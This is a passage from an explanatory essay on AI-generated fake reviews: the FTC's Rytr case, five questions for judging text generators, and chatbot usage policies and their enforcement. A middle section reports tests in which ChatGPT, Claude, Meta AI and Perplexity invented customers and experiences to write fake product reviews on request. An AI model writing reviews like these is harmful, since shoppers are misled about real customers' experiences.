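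The FTC reasoned that since Rytr had broken no law, the ban protected nobody, and so any burden it imposed was undue. Its policy argument therefore depends almost entirely on its legal one. If the tool did help people deceive shoppers, the ban had a benefit to weigh against its burden. The order doesn't name any product that the ban had kept Rytr from developing. The burden on other companies may have been greater because, as Holyoak observed, firms study settlements to see what the FTC will tolerate and may change what they do for fear of enforcement.

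The FTC still thinks AI developers can be guilty of deception. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which developers would probably break the law by steering a model's answers toward aims that users don't expect without clearly disclosing it. Techdirt's opinion piece *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that such steering is a form of editing, which the US constitution protects. The proposal is about companies that mislead their own users. Rytr's case was different because its customers got the reviews they asked for, and the people at risk were the shoppers who might read them.

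### Features that distinguish one generator from another

The arguments about Rytr suggest five questions to ask about any text generator.

*Does the tool have a field for the user's experience?* Shapo's *Free Testimonial & Review Generator* takes only a business's name and industry, so its review could describe somebody's actual visit only by luck. Shapo advises people to be honest, but also tells them they can use the review exactly as it comes. RightBlogger's *AI Review Generator* has a field for the points the user wants to make. If she enters both good and bad points, though, it writes a "broadly positive" review, which could misrepresent someone who was mostly disappointed.

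*Does the tool add facts?* A tool can ask about the user's experience and still add details the user never gave, as when a model writes in the kettle owner's review that the kettle boils quietly.

A tool can be judged partly by whether the company sells it for deception. Advertising that promised reviews "no shopper will suspect" would be conclusive evidence that it does. Rytr was less blatant, and offered to help people write "candid testimonials".

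*Does the tool allow unlimited variants?* A customer who bought one kettle might want to choose between three wordings of her review, but she has no honest use for 300.

One way to judge a tool is by whether it posts text by itself. Rytr's customers had to copy the text and post it themselves, which gave them a chance to correct it. If a tool posts its own reviews, its maker can't say they were only drafts.

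The answers matter differently for a story generator, such as Rytr's own "Story Plot".

| Feature | Rytr's review tool | A story generator |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the user's experience | Barely | No need to, because a story isn't a report |
| Adds facts | Yes, and they mislead shoppers if posted | Yes, and users want it to |
| Sold for deception | Not openly | Only if the seller promotes it for passing stories off as a person's work |
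| Limitless variants | Yes, and they could pass for many customers | Deceives nobody, but could flood a magazine |
| Posts by itself | No | Would take up editors' time if it submitted stories unread |

A story generator and Rytr's review tool can both invent a roofer with two years of experience. This is a fault only in the review tool, because shoppers would think the roofer was real. The last two features can cause trouble even without deception, as happened when *Clarkesworld* was flooded with machine-written story submissions.

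None of the five features by itself is enough to condemn a tool. A dictation app may produce unlimited text, but the user supplies all of it. The problem with Rytr's review tool was the combination of needing almost no information, making up the rest and being able to do so thousands of times.

### General-purpose chatbots and their usage policies

General-purpose chatbots can produce the same reviews. In 2024 the Consumer Federation of America gave ChatGPT a link to an office chair on Amazon and asked for six different reviews. ChatGPT invented six customers who gave the chair three to five stars, including one who had used it for over a month and another whose back pain had improved. Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI and Perplexity also wrote fake reviews on request. When Consumer Reports asked ChatGPT for ten "fake five star reviews" of a restaurant, it wrote them, labeled as fake in the heading.

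Consumer Reports would still treat ChatGPT more leniently than Rytr. People use ChatGPT for a very wide range of tasks, so it is harder to anticipate every abuse, and restrictions are more likely to interfere with useful tasks. Some requests for fake reviews are also legitimate. A novelist might need one for a plot, and Meng and colleagues had a model write 25 to test whether people could recognise them. Consumer Reports nonetheless thinks there is a strong case that ChatGPT's developer should make fake reviews harder to get.

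OpenAI's January 2024 usage policies prohibited people building products on its models from generating fake online engagement, such as comments and reviews, and from impersonating a person or organisation without consent. Anthropic's 2024 policy also prohibited fake reviews, and Google's prohibited impersonating someone to deceive. Developers revise these policies often, so their wording is a poor guide to what a model will refuse.

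A rule against impersonating people may not cover a seller's invented buyer or the nurse persona on the forum, because neither is a real person. A rule against fake reviews covers the buyer. OpenAI's 2024 policies dealt with cases like the nurse by requiring automated systems to disclose that they were AI unless it was obvious.

The chatbots wrote the reviews in these tests anyway, which suggests the companies were relying on customers to obey the rules. Cox had a similar rule in its contracts, but according to the music companies, Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Such a rule may help a company in court by making it harder to argue that the company encouraged misuse, but it does little to protect shoppers if nobody enforces it.

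Enforcement also reduces privacy, because a developer has to monitor what its customers write, and some of them use chatbots for very private matters. Counting requests for reviews would be less intrusive than reading everything. If a seller has a chatbot write fifty reviews of a kettle and posts them under fifty names, the review site may think they came from unrelated customers, but the developer can see that one account requested them all.
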